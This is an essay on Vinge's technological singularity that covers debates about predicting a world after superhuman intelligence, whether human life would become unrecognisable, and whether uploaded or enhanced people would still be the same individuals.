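For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in 1998. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open email discussion ran for two weeks.

Hanson's own comment disputed the claim that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already have general theories of minds, languages and computation that apply to minds unlike their own. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall.

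Economics gives some idea of what might be predictable beyond superhuman intelligence. In a 1994 essay, Hanson considered a future in which people can copy human minds into computers. Making another copy would be profitable whenever a copy earned more than it cost to run, so wages would fall close to that cost. The argument requires cheap copying and competition, but no assumptions about what the copies think. It would fail if a government or a single owner restricted the copying.

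In the email discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the software developer Hal Finney pointed out that insects predict some human behaviour. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and fleas and cockroaches have done well by living near us. They predict the part of our behaviour that matters to them, and Finney thought that Hanson's reasoning from natural selection might let us predict posthumans in the same way.

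The arithmetic of selection applies to anything that copies itself. If one line of programs starts with 1% of the total and grows by 11% in each round of copying, while all the others grow by 10%, it will have 99% after about 1,000 rounds. This would take about 25,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than three years with one round a day. Faster minds would make the forecast that the faster-growing line takes over come true sooner. But the forecast needs many competing lines that pass on their traits, and Bostrom suspected that there might be only one agent in charge, which would leave nothing to select between.

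Finney's comparison is less reassuring than he made it sound. Insects evolved alongside people for thousands of generations, and we would have no such preparation for superhuman intelligence. Even insects' preparation doesn't always protect them, since a cockroach's instinct to run from large moving shapes is no help against poisoned bait.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured strong unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with a vast unconscious system giving it extraordinarily good intuitions. We could imagine such a creature fairly well, because our own minds also do most of their work unconsciously. He was still confident of his milder claim that progress would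 become harder to understand.

Hanson replied that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. They still disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of progress could produce a world we cannot imagine, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machine. When Vinge declined to defend a particular timetable, Hanson complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. That is a little harsh, since Vinge's narrower claim is still about whether we could understand the changes, not just how big they would be, but it is much weaker than the claim that nothing can be predicted beyond superhuman intelligence.

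### Limits that bind any mind

Few people have argued that no constraint on the future can be known. Yudkowsky came close in 1998, when he wrote that evolution, the large-scale laws of physics and game theory would all fail as guides. In the same exchange, Broderick thought that perhaps none of the lessons of history would help us after the middle of this century, except possibly game theory and the laws of physics.

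The physicist Michael Nielsen gave examples of what physics already rules out. Relativity makes it very unlikely that anyone will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982 two groups used only physics from the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Vinge agreed that the examples showed some clear goals to be unattainable.

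No amount of intelligence can remove some limits on prediction. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a pinball whose position becomes about five times more uncertain with each bounce. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom becomes as large as the discs the ball is hitting. Measuring the ball a thousand times more finely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. An intelligent machine might still control the result without predicting it, by nudging the ball as it moves.

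These constraints hold as long as present physics is roughly right, but they would still allow computing to grow many trillions of times. They rule out perpetual motion machines, but they don't help us predict how posthumans will live, such as whether they will keep pets.

### Popper and the opacity of every age

Chess has fixed rules, so predicting who will win does not require foreseeing any new kind of knowledge. History does. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that this makes the course of history unpredictable:

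1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No scientific method can predict the future growth of our knowledge, because anyone who knew today what we will discover tomorrow would have discovered it already.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the second step with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the forecast, he has to describe a wheel, and in doing so he invents it. Popper applied the step to calculating machines as well as people, so by his argument a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either.

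Popper himself said that the argument does not rule out forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions, such as Hanson's. People can also foresee that a question will be answered without foreseeing the answer. In 1990 the planners of the Human Genome Project expected to finish in fifteen years, and it took thirteen, but they could not have said what the sequence would be.

If Popper is right, however, the future has always been unpredictable in this sense. People in 1500 could not foresee the knowledge of 1700, just as we cannot foresee that of 2200, with or without superintelligence. Michael Lorrey drew a similar conclusion in the 1998 email discussion, writing that the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future". Like Broderick, he expected the horizon to recede as people approached it, in his case because they would become more capable and see further.

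Vinge agreed that "horizon" would be the better word for someone who became superhuman, but he preferred "singularity" for everyone else. He wrote that the flexible human mind could adjust to earlier technological horizons, while this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee or a goldfish and a person.

Vinge's obstacle differs from Popper's, which disappears once someone makes the discovery. Nobody in 1600 could have foreseen radio, but a patient teacher with a working set could have explained it to an educated person of the time. Vinge's obstacle would remain, because people could watch what the new minds did and still not understand it. So the coming change is special only if we will be unable to understand it even afterwards, and Vinge had no decisive argument for that claim.

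People may be able to understand each step of a machine's reasoning but not keep up with it. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million chess positions a second. A person could understand how it evaluated any one of them, but would need about 380 years to check one second of its search at a rate of one position a minute. Hanson points out that groups understand things that no single member does, and a large enough team could divide up the checking. But if machines act on their conclusions within seconds, an explanation that arrives years later is of little use to the people affected.

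### Extrapolating to the point where extrapolation fails

Vinge based his dates for superhuman intelligence largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. One objection is that if trends are reliable enough to forecast the singularity, it is odd that they would become unreliable as soon as it arrives, and if they are already unreliable, there is no reason to trust the forecast.

Vinge's forecast of when superhuman intelligence will arrive may be wrong, but it can be consistent with his claim that what follows is unpredictable. An engineer can use the rise of a lake to forecast when it will spill over its dam, but not to forecast the water level afterwards. Similarly, Vinge extends the hardware trend only for as long as human engineers are producing it.

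Other forecasters do run into the contradiction. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky distinguishes the claim that change accelerates smoothly from the claim that superhuman minds are unpredictable, and complains that people combine them. Kurzweil's 1999 book, for example, has a chapter on 2099. Anyone who describes that year by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is assuming that the new minds will continue the trend that human minds set.

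Vinge made several forecasts about the world after superhuman intelligence, which are incompatible with the claim that this future is completely unknowable. He expected progress to be much faster, each generation of minds to build a cleverer one in less time, and pieces of a self to be copied and merged. He also thought that humanity might die out. He admitted that he enjoyed such speculation, usually after acknowledging that he was in no position to do it.

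Bostrom also noted that if nothing about the world after the singularity could be known, nobody would have a reason to try to bring it about in one way rather than another. Vinge did not accept that conclusion, and wrote that if the transition is slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death".

Broderick also needs forecasts, since premises (5) and (6) are about life after the Spike. They are consistent with premise (4) if it means only that the details can't be predicted, and perhaps if it means that only a rough outline can be. But if even the general kind of world can't be predicted, nobody can say in advance that life there will be unrecognisable.

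## What would count as unrecognisable human life

Premise (5) is that human life becomes unrecognisable. In Kurzweil's version, as *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it, today's society will be as remote to people after the singularity as Ice Age foragers are to us. Whether the claim is true depends on who is supposed to recognise what.

The person judging whether human life has become unrecognisable could be a visitor carried forward in time, who sees the result but none of the steps. It could also be someone who lives through the change and sees each step as it comes, or someone today who hears a description of the future and can't make sense of it.

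Four aspects of human life might become unrecognisable: material surroundings (houses, tools, transport), work and institutions (how people get a living and who gives the orders), relationships and aims (whom people love and what they want), and experience itself (what it is like to see, remember or think). These four do not have to change together.

### Visitors from the past

A forager who walked into an early farming village would find much that was new, such as fields, pens, grain stores and more belongings than anyone could carry. The work would seem odd too, because people tended a crop for months before they could eat it. But the forager would recognise parents with children, shared meals, quarrels and funerals.

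Some foragers seem to have coped with the arrival of farming. In 2013, Ruth Bollongino and colleagues reported in *Science* on bones from a cave near Hagen in Germany. Some of the people there were still living on wild food and freshwater fish more than 2,000 years after farmers reached central Europe, and their DNA was typical of the earlier hunter-gatherers. These foragers must have known about farming villages throughout that time, but they kept their way of life.

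In a 2015 essay that Gizmodo republished, the blogger Tim Urban imagines a time traveller bringing a man from 1750 to 2015 and showing him cars, live sport from a thousand miles away and a phone that shows the face of someone across the country. Urban thinks the man might die of shock. If the man then went home and fetched someone from 1500, 1750 would surprise that visitor but not kill him. To cause a fatal shock, he would have to fetch a forager from about 12,000 BC. That forager would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to someone who had never encountered fire or language. Urban takes the shrinking gaps as evidence for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

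Something close to this happened in 1911, when a man of about fifty walked out of the hills near Oroville in California. He was the last of the Yahi, who had hidden from settlers for decades, and anthropologists called him Ishi. He lived in a San Francisco museum until he died of tuberculosis in 1916, and in that time he learned to use the streetcars, earned wages and made friends. According to Theodora Kroeber's biography, the size of the crowds impressed him more than the tall buildings. In a talk that Knowledge at Wharton summarised, Urban likewise said that seeing so many people in one place would shock his forager. Ishi is only one case, and he had watched trains from the hills for years, but his experience suggests that Urban's visitors would survive the shock.

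Three gaps are also very few to extrapolate from. The second is about a seventh of the first, and the third is about a fiftieth of the second. The next gap would end around 2050 if it were a seventh of the third, but would have ended in 2020 if it were a fiftieth. Urban suggested that we might be as astonished by 2030 as his man from 1750 was by 2015. Someone brought from 2015 to December 2026 would certainly be astonished by programs that hold conversations and prove famous theorems, but could still drive home, cook dinner and pay the rent.

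### Krugman's kitchens

In Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross and Paul Krugman talk science fiction and economics* (2009), the economist Paul Krugman reverses the test by imagining people sent into the past and asking whether they could cope. He argues that someone today would find a 1950s kitchen a little cramped but would know what to do. A cook from the 1950s might just manage in a 1909 kitchen, but a cook from 1909 would be hopeless in one from 1859. Krugman concludes that the physical side of daily life changed most between 1840 and the 1920s, with nothing comparable since.

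The economist Tyler Cowen agreed from experience. In *The Kitchen Test* (Marginal Revolution, 2011), he wrote that he cooked in a 1950s kitchen that suited him fine and used the microwave reluctantly. He quoted the economic historian Alexander Field, who counted only the dishwasher, the waste disposer and the microwave as truly revolutionary kitchen appliances of the previous eighty years.

Urban reached the opposite conclusion for much the same period. He thinks a teenager sent from 2015 to 1985 would be more out of place than one sent from 1985 to 1955, because the first would have to do without the internet and a mobile phone. Both men can be right, because Krugman was comparing cookers and Urban was comparing phones. Krugman granted that nobody thirty years earlier had foreseen online searches. Anyone who wants to show acceleration, or the lack of it, can choose an object that supports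 their case, much as a compiler of milestones can choose events.

Whether life has become unrecognisable also depends on which households are compared. History Matters' *Model kitchens* compares a showcase kitchen of 1899, which had a wood stove, with one of 1924, which had an electric stove. Many families could not afford the newer kitchen. City dwellers who visited the rural South in 1940 could still see the living conditions of 1870, and were often horrified.

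Changes in people's surroundings can also give a misleading impression of how their work has changed. By 1960, 70% of American homes had vacuum cleaners, but according to American Heritage they did not save housewives' labour, because they arrived just as domestic servants were disappearing and wives were left to do the cleaning themselves. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of servants fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million while the number of households grew from 20.3 million to 24.4 million, so the number of servants per thousand households fell from 91 to 58.

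The table applies the test to all four aspects of life.

| | Forager shown a farming village | Visitor from 1750 shown 2015 | Visitor from the 1950s shown 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Strange, but simple to explain | Mostly unrecognisable | Familiar house and street, baffling phone |
| Work and institutions | Sowing, storage and fixed property are new | Most jobs are new; courts, armies and churches are familiar | Mostly familiar, apart from work done on screens |
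| Relationships and aims | Familiar | Mostly familiar, though slavery is illegal and women vote | Familiar, with different rules about sex and marriage |
| Character of experience | The same, as far as anyone can tell | The same | The same |

These are rough judgements, but the bottom row is hard to dispute, because human brains have changed very little since people first farmed.

### How small steps add up

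In Krugman's kitchen example, people from adjacent periods can mostly manage in each other's kitchens, but people from the first and last periods cannot. Recognisability is like similarity between shades of paint, where each shade can look the same as the next although the first and the last are plainly different.

Suppose that each generation of 25 years replaces 5% of everyday practices, and that a way of life is recognisable to someone who knows at least half of its practices. Each generation would recognise its children's way of life, because it would know 95% of the practices. Someone from 13 generations earlier would know 51% of them, and someone from 14 generations earlier would know 49%, so life would become unrecognisable after about 350 years.

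This makes premise (5) too easy to satisfy. Any society that keeps changing becomes unrecognisable to its distant ancestors, even if the pace is steady and there is no Spike. By Urban's test, this has already happened at least twice. The premise needs a time limit to be a claim about the Spike, and the natural limit is one lifetime. In the example, change at ten times the pace would replace half of everyday practices in 35 years, well within a lifetime.

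Some people have already lived through changes that came close to making human life unrecognisable. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) describes someone who lived from 1860 to 1960 and saw cars and aeroplanes replace horses and electricity enter the home. That person could watch and hear John Kennedy in the living room, though nobody of that generation could have expected to see or hear Abraham Lincoln. Kay, an economist, suspected that technology was changing no faster in 1998 than in earlier decades, because internet shopping seemed minor compared with these changes.

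Life in the highlands of New Guinea changed within one lifetime. In the early 1930s Australian gold prospectors walked into valleys where perhaps a million people farmed with stone tools and knew nothing of the outside world. Many took the strangers for the spirits of their dead. Half a century later Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed some of the witnesses for their film *First Contact*. The witnesses by then lived in an independent country with elections and a coffee trade, and could laugh about their mistake.

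Ishi and the highlanders had people who could show them what a streetcar or a ballot paper was for, an advantage that people going through a Spike would lack.

### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and John Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert thought that, in the real crisis, even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a far riskier decision.

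If people's thoughts and conversations sped up as well, none of this would matter, since the same history would just take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which the century still lasts a hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the usual pace, an American president's four-year term would span forty years of invention. A child's thirteen years at school would span 130 years of it, so much of what they learned at the start would be out of date by the end.

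Speed matters because it removes the time people normally have to absorb a change. When a change takes a generation, children grow up with it and their parents can ignore it, but when it takes two or three years, adults have to learn it and then its replacement, while nobody has enough experience to teach them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers could help significantly, but still expect people's brains and the fixed schedules of institutions to limit good decisions.

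Some researchers expect scientific progress to accelerate unevenly. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, and fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. Someone might see science transformed over a decade and still live in the same house.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably bring a century of progress in under ten years. Their main reason is that they estimate AI's total research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. The forecast depends on turning a huge quantity of AI labour into new technology, and bottlenecks in experiments and judgement put that in doubt. But the thought experiment is sound whatever causes the speed-up.

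### The feeling that life is speeding up

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *Social Acceleration* (2005, in English 2013) that people have long been living with a milder version of this. He distinguishes faster technology from faster social change and a faster pace of life. When social change speeds up, what people know about jobs, families and customs goes out of date sooner, and when the pace of life speeds up, they try to fit more into each day. Faster technology saves time on each task, but it often fails to slow the pace of life because people do more of whatever has become quicker. If a message takes a quarter as long to write as a letter did and people write eight times as many, they spend twice as long on correspondence.

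His account of social change bears directly on premise (5). He argues that the basic patterns of work and family life took several generations to change in early modern Europe. By the industrial age they changed about once a generation, so a son could expect a different life from his father's. Now they change more than once in a generation, and a person can expect several occupations and perhaps several families.

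The evidence for this is mixed. The median American worker in 2024 had been with their current employer for 3.9 years, up from 3.5 in 1983, although the median for men aged 25 and over fell from 5.9 years to about 5. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that American men had at least six more hours of leisure a week in 2003 than in 1965. That fits Rosa's paradox, since people still felt rushed, but it also shows that feeling rushed is a poor measure of how fast life is changing. In 1881 the neurologist George Beard was already blaming the telegraph and steam power for an epidemic of nervous exhaustion. Americans complained about the pace of life both during the rapid change of Beard's time and during the slow productivity growth after 1970.

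### The case for a familiar future

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thinks a singularity is under way but that it will not feel like one. In a February 2025 post quoted in PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on Earth will be capable of accomplishing*, he forecast that life would go on "mostly the same" in the short run. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, but he expected those years to be wildly different from any earlier time in other important ways.

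Altman's explanation is that wonders become routine. People who were amazed that a program could write a good paragraph soon wondered when it would write a good novel. He thinks the curve of progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and that living through it will be "impressive but manageable". By July 2026 he thought the singularity had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this with Kurzweil's unmistakable break, since Altman's transformation begins while daily life still seems normal. In Altman's version, a singularity can begin before premise (5) is true.

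The remark about the curve holds for exponential growth but fails for anything faster. A quantity that follows the hyperbola 100/(100 − t) grows 11% in the five years after year 50 and 100% in the five years after year 90, so coping with one period doesn't show that people could cope with a later one. Altman himself expects the rate of progress to keep rising, and he raises the possibility of doing a decade's research in a month.

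Psychologists have evidence that people get used to a great deal. In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman asked 22 lottery winners, 22 similar people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.0, the comparison group 3.8 and the accident victims 3.0, which was clearly lower but still above the middle of the scale. The groups were small, and the study did not follow anyone over time. Larger studies that followed people for years found less complete adaptation. Richard Lucas and colleagues tracked more than 24,000 Germans for fifteen years and reported in 2004 that people who lost their jobs recovered, on average, much but not all of their satisfaction with life, even after they found work again. Lucas later found that people with lasting disabilities adapted little.

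People also adapt to prosperity. In *Technology and the triumph of pessimism*, Krugman recalls Edward Bellamy's 1888 novel *Looking Backward*, in which a man from the 1880s wakes in the year 2000 and is astonished to hear a live orchestra over a kind of speakerphone. The man supposes that if his own age had given everyone good music at home, it would have thought human happiness complete. Almost everyone in a rich country now has good music at home, but hardly anyone thinks happiness is complete.

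How well people adapt to change is evidence of how content they are, but a contented life can still be unrecognisable to an ancestor. People who adapt also revise their idea of what is normal, so they are the least likely to notice how much their lives have changed. A survey that found people happy in 2060 would not establish whether someone from 2026 could make sense of their lives.

The persistence of basic aims is better evidence. In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown listed hundreds of traits found in every society anthropologists have described, including marriage, jokes, gossip, music and mourning. Those societies include foragers, farmers and factory workers, so the aims survived the two largest changes in how people live. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz uses the same fact to argue against Altman. People in 1000 BC also loved their families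 and swam in lakes, so by that standard almost any decade would count as "not wildly different" unless everyone died. He also doubts that people have got used to AI, and thinks they are busy and have found ways to ignore most of it.

Mowshowitz is right that the bar is low, but it is still informative. Urban imagines a visitor from 1750 dying of shock at modern surroundings, but such a visitor would still understand a wedding. Someone who calls the future unrecognisable needs to explain whether they mean the surroundings or customs such as weddings.

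### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason to expect life to stay familiar in "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025). They place AI alongside electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They argue that an invention changes life in stages. Researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations rearrange themselves around them. The later stages can go only as fast as people and institutions change. American factories got their big productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers before small electric motors were of much use.

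Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI being weak. GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, and some of them moved towards the pair's view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that anyone who did so because of GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis. By the same reasoning, the mathematical proofs of 2026 do not refute it.

Figures from late 2026 support both sides. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. No earlier technology reached so many people so fast, and electricity took decades. Yet US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, compared with about 3.6% in the month ChatGPT came out. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated such a gap between wide use and small effects on work.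 They cited a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The unemployment rate is a weak test of whether work is recognisable. About two in five American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than two in a hundred do now, yet unemployment shows no upward trend over that time. A rate of 4.0% shows that AI has not suddenly removed large numbers of jobs, but it does not measure how much the work in those jobs has changed.

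Two replies to Narayanan and Kapoor concern the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that their forecasts seem to include systems that think much as people do, and asks how anyone could call that normal. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting a recognisable labour market in 2035, but she thinks it matters more whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Slow diffusion would delay such a change without preventing it.

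### Experiences that description cannot convey

Foragers and factory workers shared basic aims because they had much the same brains. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, and Altman expects at least some to "plug in" to brain–computer interfaces while many others live much as before. If such interfaces changed how people perceive or think, the bottom row of the table would change for the first time.

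The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why such a change is hard to judge beforehand. An experience can teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way, as tasting durian does for someone who has never tried it. It can also change what they care about. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both, and her main everyday example is having a first child. A rational choice normally involves weighing how good each outcome would be, but people who have never had the experience don't know what it would be like, and may judge it by different preferences afterwards.

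Paul's critics reply that one can ask people who have already made the choice. Her own example of becoming a vampire shows the limits of this. In it, all your friends who have become vampires say that it is wonderful and that you cannot understand until you join them, but becoming vampires may be what made them enthusiastic. The first person to plug in would have no such testimony to consult.

Having a child, however, does not make life unrecognisable. Childless people know roughly what parents do all day and why, and parents remember life before. Paul's idea therefore gives a moderate sense of "unrecognisable", in which someone can understand a description of a future life without knowing what it would be like to live it.

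The philosopher Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) gives the strongest sense of "unrecognisable". Nagel proposed that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats presumably are conscious, and they find their way by listening for echoes of their own cries. A person can imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down and eating insects, but this shows only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he thought human concepts might never capture that. The man from 1750 could learn to use a phone in an afternoon, but a posthuman's life could stay unrecognisable to him however long anyone spent explaining it, because an explanation would not give him new senses.

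Nagel's barrier is not complete. Some blind people, such as the American teacher Daniel Kish, click their tongues and judge the shape and distance of objects from the echoes. Lore Thaler and colleagues found in 2011 that two such experts processed the echoes in brain regions that sighted people use for vision. In a later study, sighted volunteers learned basic echolocation in ten weeks. This did not give them a bat's experience, but they could now connect some experience to a description that had meant little to them. The barrier already exists between people who have seen since birth and people who have never seen, yet they live, work and joke together.

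Human life would become unrecognisable in Nagel's sense only if brains were changed or new kinds of mind were created. New technology that left people themselves unaltered would not be enough, even if it arrived ten times as fast as it does now. Brain implants so far mostly restore lost abilities, such as hearing or control of a cursor, so there is little evidence about how far such changes could go or how soon. If Altman is right that only some people will choose them, those people's lives would be unrecognisable to others living at the same time. People who had changed would remember what life was like before, provided they were still the same people, but the others would know the new experience only from their descriptions.

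## Whether transformed people would still be us

If technology changed how people perceive and think, those who came through the Spike might remember our lives without being us. This is the identity half of premise (6). "Still us" can mean at least three things.

- **The same individual.** You and one child in an old class photograph are a single individual, however little you now have in common.
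- **The same species.** Members of *Homo sapiens* belong together by descent and biology, whatever they think or want.
- **The same cares.** People can keep or lose the attachments, projects and values that mattered to them before.

In *Personal Identity*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Olson warns that everyday speech confuses being the same individual with having the same character. When a woman loses much of her memory, her friends may call her a different person, but they mean that she has changed a great deal, which she can only have done if she still exists. A religious convert is also the same individual with different cares. Nor does sharing someone's cares make you that person, since a grandchild could have all of a grandparent's cares and still be someone else.

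### What a posthuman is

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity. By this he means a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities:

- **Healthspan** is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body.
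- **Cognition** covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as understanding music, humour or mathematics.
- **Emotion** is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

Under this definition, a single capacity far beyond the current human range is enough to make someone posthuman. Someone with an ordinary mind who stayed fit until the age of 500 would be posthuman and still a member of our species. Taken literally, the definition also covers a superintelligent machine that was never human, but the question of identity arises only for posthumans who began as people or descend from them.

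### Three approaches to survival

Most philosophers who have written on personal identity in the past century think that a person survives through some kind of psychological continuity. Derek Parfit gave the best-known version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two stages of a life are psychologically connected if direct links hold between them, such as a memory of an experience, an intention and the later act, or a lasting trait. They are continuous if an overlapping chain of strong connections joins them. An old woman who has forgotten her student days is continuous with the student if she remembered those days as a middle-aged lawyer. For Parfit, a future person is you if that person is continuous with you and nobody else is. He also argued that identity is not what matters, and that connectedness and continuity give you reason to care about a future person whether or not that person is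 you.

Olson defends animalism, the view that we are biological organisms. On the usual version, an organism lasts as long as its biological life does, whatever happens to its mind. If surgeons moved your brain into another head, you would be left with an empty skull, and the other person would have received an organ transplant. Animalists generally concede that this is hard to accept, but they think it is worse to deny that we are animals. If you are not the animal in your chair, and that animal has a working brain, there seem to be two thinkers in the chair and no way for you to tell which one you are.

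*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) is an excerpt from a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers on uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. It appears in a book that Broderick co-edited. Chalmers leans towards a psychological view of personal identity but is unsure of it, so he weighs the arguments for each method of uploading separately.

| Case | Parfit's psychological continuity | Animalism | Chalmers |
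|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a brain neuron by neuron | Same individual | Same individual only if the living body survives | Probably the same individual |
| Scanning and copying a mind | Same individual if there is one successor; with two, neither is | The copy is never the same individual | Unsure, but inclined to think people could survive it |
| Radical enhancement over a few years | Same individual if no step is too large | Same individual if the organism lives | Same individual if each stage is continuous with the last |
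| Slow change across generations | Different individuals | Different individuals | Different individuals |

Philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34% favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological one. In a larger survey in 2020, about 27% said that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be survival, and 54% said it would be death.

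### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Chalmers imagines tiny devices that each learn to do the work of one neuron and then take its place. In his example they replace 1% of a man's brain each month for 100 months. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the devices would have to replace about 330 every second.

Chalmers asks whether the result is conscious before asking whether it is the same man. If each device behaves exactly like the neuron it replaces, the patient talks and acts as before. His consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. Chalmers finds it very unlikely that replacing a single neuron would make it vanish. If it faded, the patient might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked the same. Chalmers finds this implausible as well, so he concludes that consciousness would stay.

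Some stroke patients are blind and deny it, which shows that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. But those patients also walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient would move around normally. His argument is weaker in assuming that a computer can reproduce everything about a neuron that matters to the mind, which nobody has shown.

The argument about identity goes step by step. If the patient after one month is the original man, the patient after two months is the patient after one, and so on, then the patient after 100 months is the original man. Anyone who denies this has to say in which month he died, and in the end at which neuron. Adults lose about one neuron a second from the outer layer of the brain, and nobody thinks any one of those losses is fatal.

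According to animalism, the answer depends on the body. If the devices are inside the skull of a living body, they are an artificial organ, like an artificial heart, and the animal plausibly survives, though animalists could disagree about how much of an organism can be artificial. If the devices send the processing to a distant computer and the body then dies, the man dies too, however accurately the program reproduces his memories.

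### Scanning and copying a mind

Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and runs a copy of it on a computer. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's house and friends, because BioDave is Dave. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

But Chalmers also has an argument for the opposite conclusion. If Dave survives replacement over 100 months, he should survive it over a few hours, and if over hours, then over minutes or seconds. The limit of this series is replacing the whole brain at once, which is hardly different from destroying it and starting a copy.

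The two arguments cannot both be sound. Someone who expects to survive copying can answer the first by comparing it to fission, the splitting of one person into two. Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) describes such a case, in which surgeons put the two halves of a brain into two bodies. The original person might survive, in every way worth caring about, as both. Someone who expects to die can answer the second argument by saying that the intermediate stages preserve identity, just as a ship remains the same ship when its crew replace the planks one at a time, while a duplicate built from scratch is a different ship.

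Chalmers leans towards the view that people would survive uploading. He would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain, but would happily choose to have it replaced gradually. Clas Weber's 2025 paper "Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading" again defended the idea that people could survive some methods of uploading but not others.

Parfit argues that identity cannot be what matters, because it can depend on how many copies of you exist. On his criterion, if technicians destroy your brain and run your mind on one computer, the result is you. If they also run it on a second computer, neither result is you, since they are two people and you are one. Yet the mind on the first computer is exactly the same in both cases, so it would be absurd to see the first case as survival and fear the second as death.

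The philosopher David Lewis disagreed, holding that when a person splits, two people had been sharing one life all along. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, applies this to survival insurance from a science fiction novel. A company records your mind from time to time, and after a fatal accident it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. If the accident happens 29 days after the last recording, the survivor wakes with no memory of those days. On Lewis's account, two people shared your life until the recording, and the one who lived through the 29 days has died. While they shared every thought, neither could have wished for his own survival in particular, but they could wish that at least one of them would survive, or that both would. The insurance satisfies the first wish but not the second, and Lewis suggested that people who would feel safe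 with it care mainly about the first.

### Radical enhancement over a few years

Bostrom considers whether an ordinary man named Joe Bloggs could become the composer Joseph Haydn. Bloggs would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills, so the change would probably end his existence. Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman is different because people could keep what they have and add to it.

Bostrom sets out the conditions under which the case for survival would be strongest. The person gains new capacities while keeping the old ones, and can still use the old ones from time to time. The changes happen gradually over a long period, and the person freely and competently chooses each step. Old memories, many basic desires and many relationships remain, and the change fits the person's life story. Bostrom thinks people could survive even if some of these conditions failed. His main reason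 is that an infant changes enormously in becoming an adult, and either the adult is the same individual or this kind of identity is not worth worrying about.

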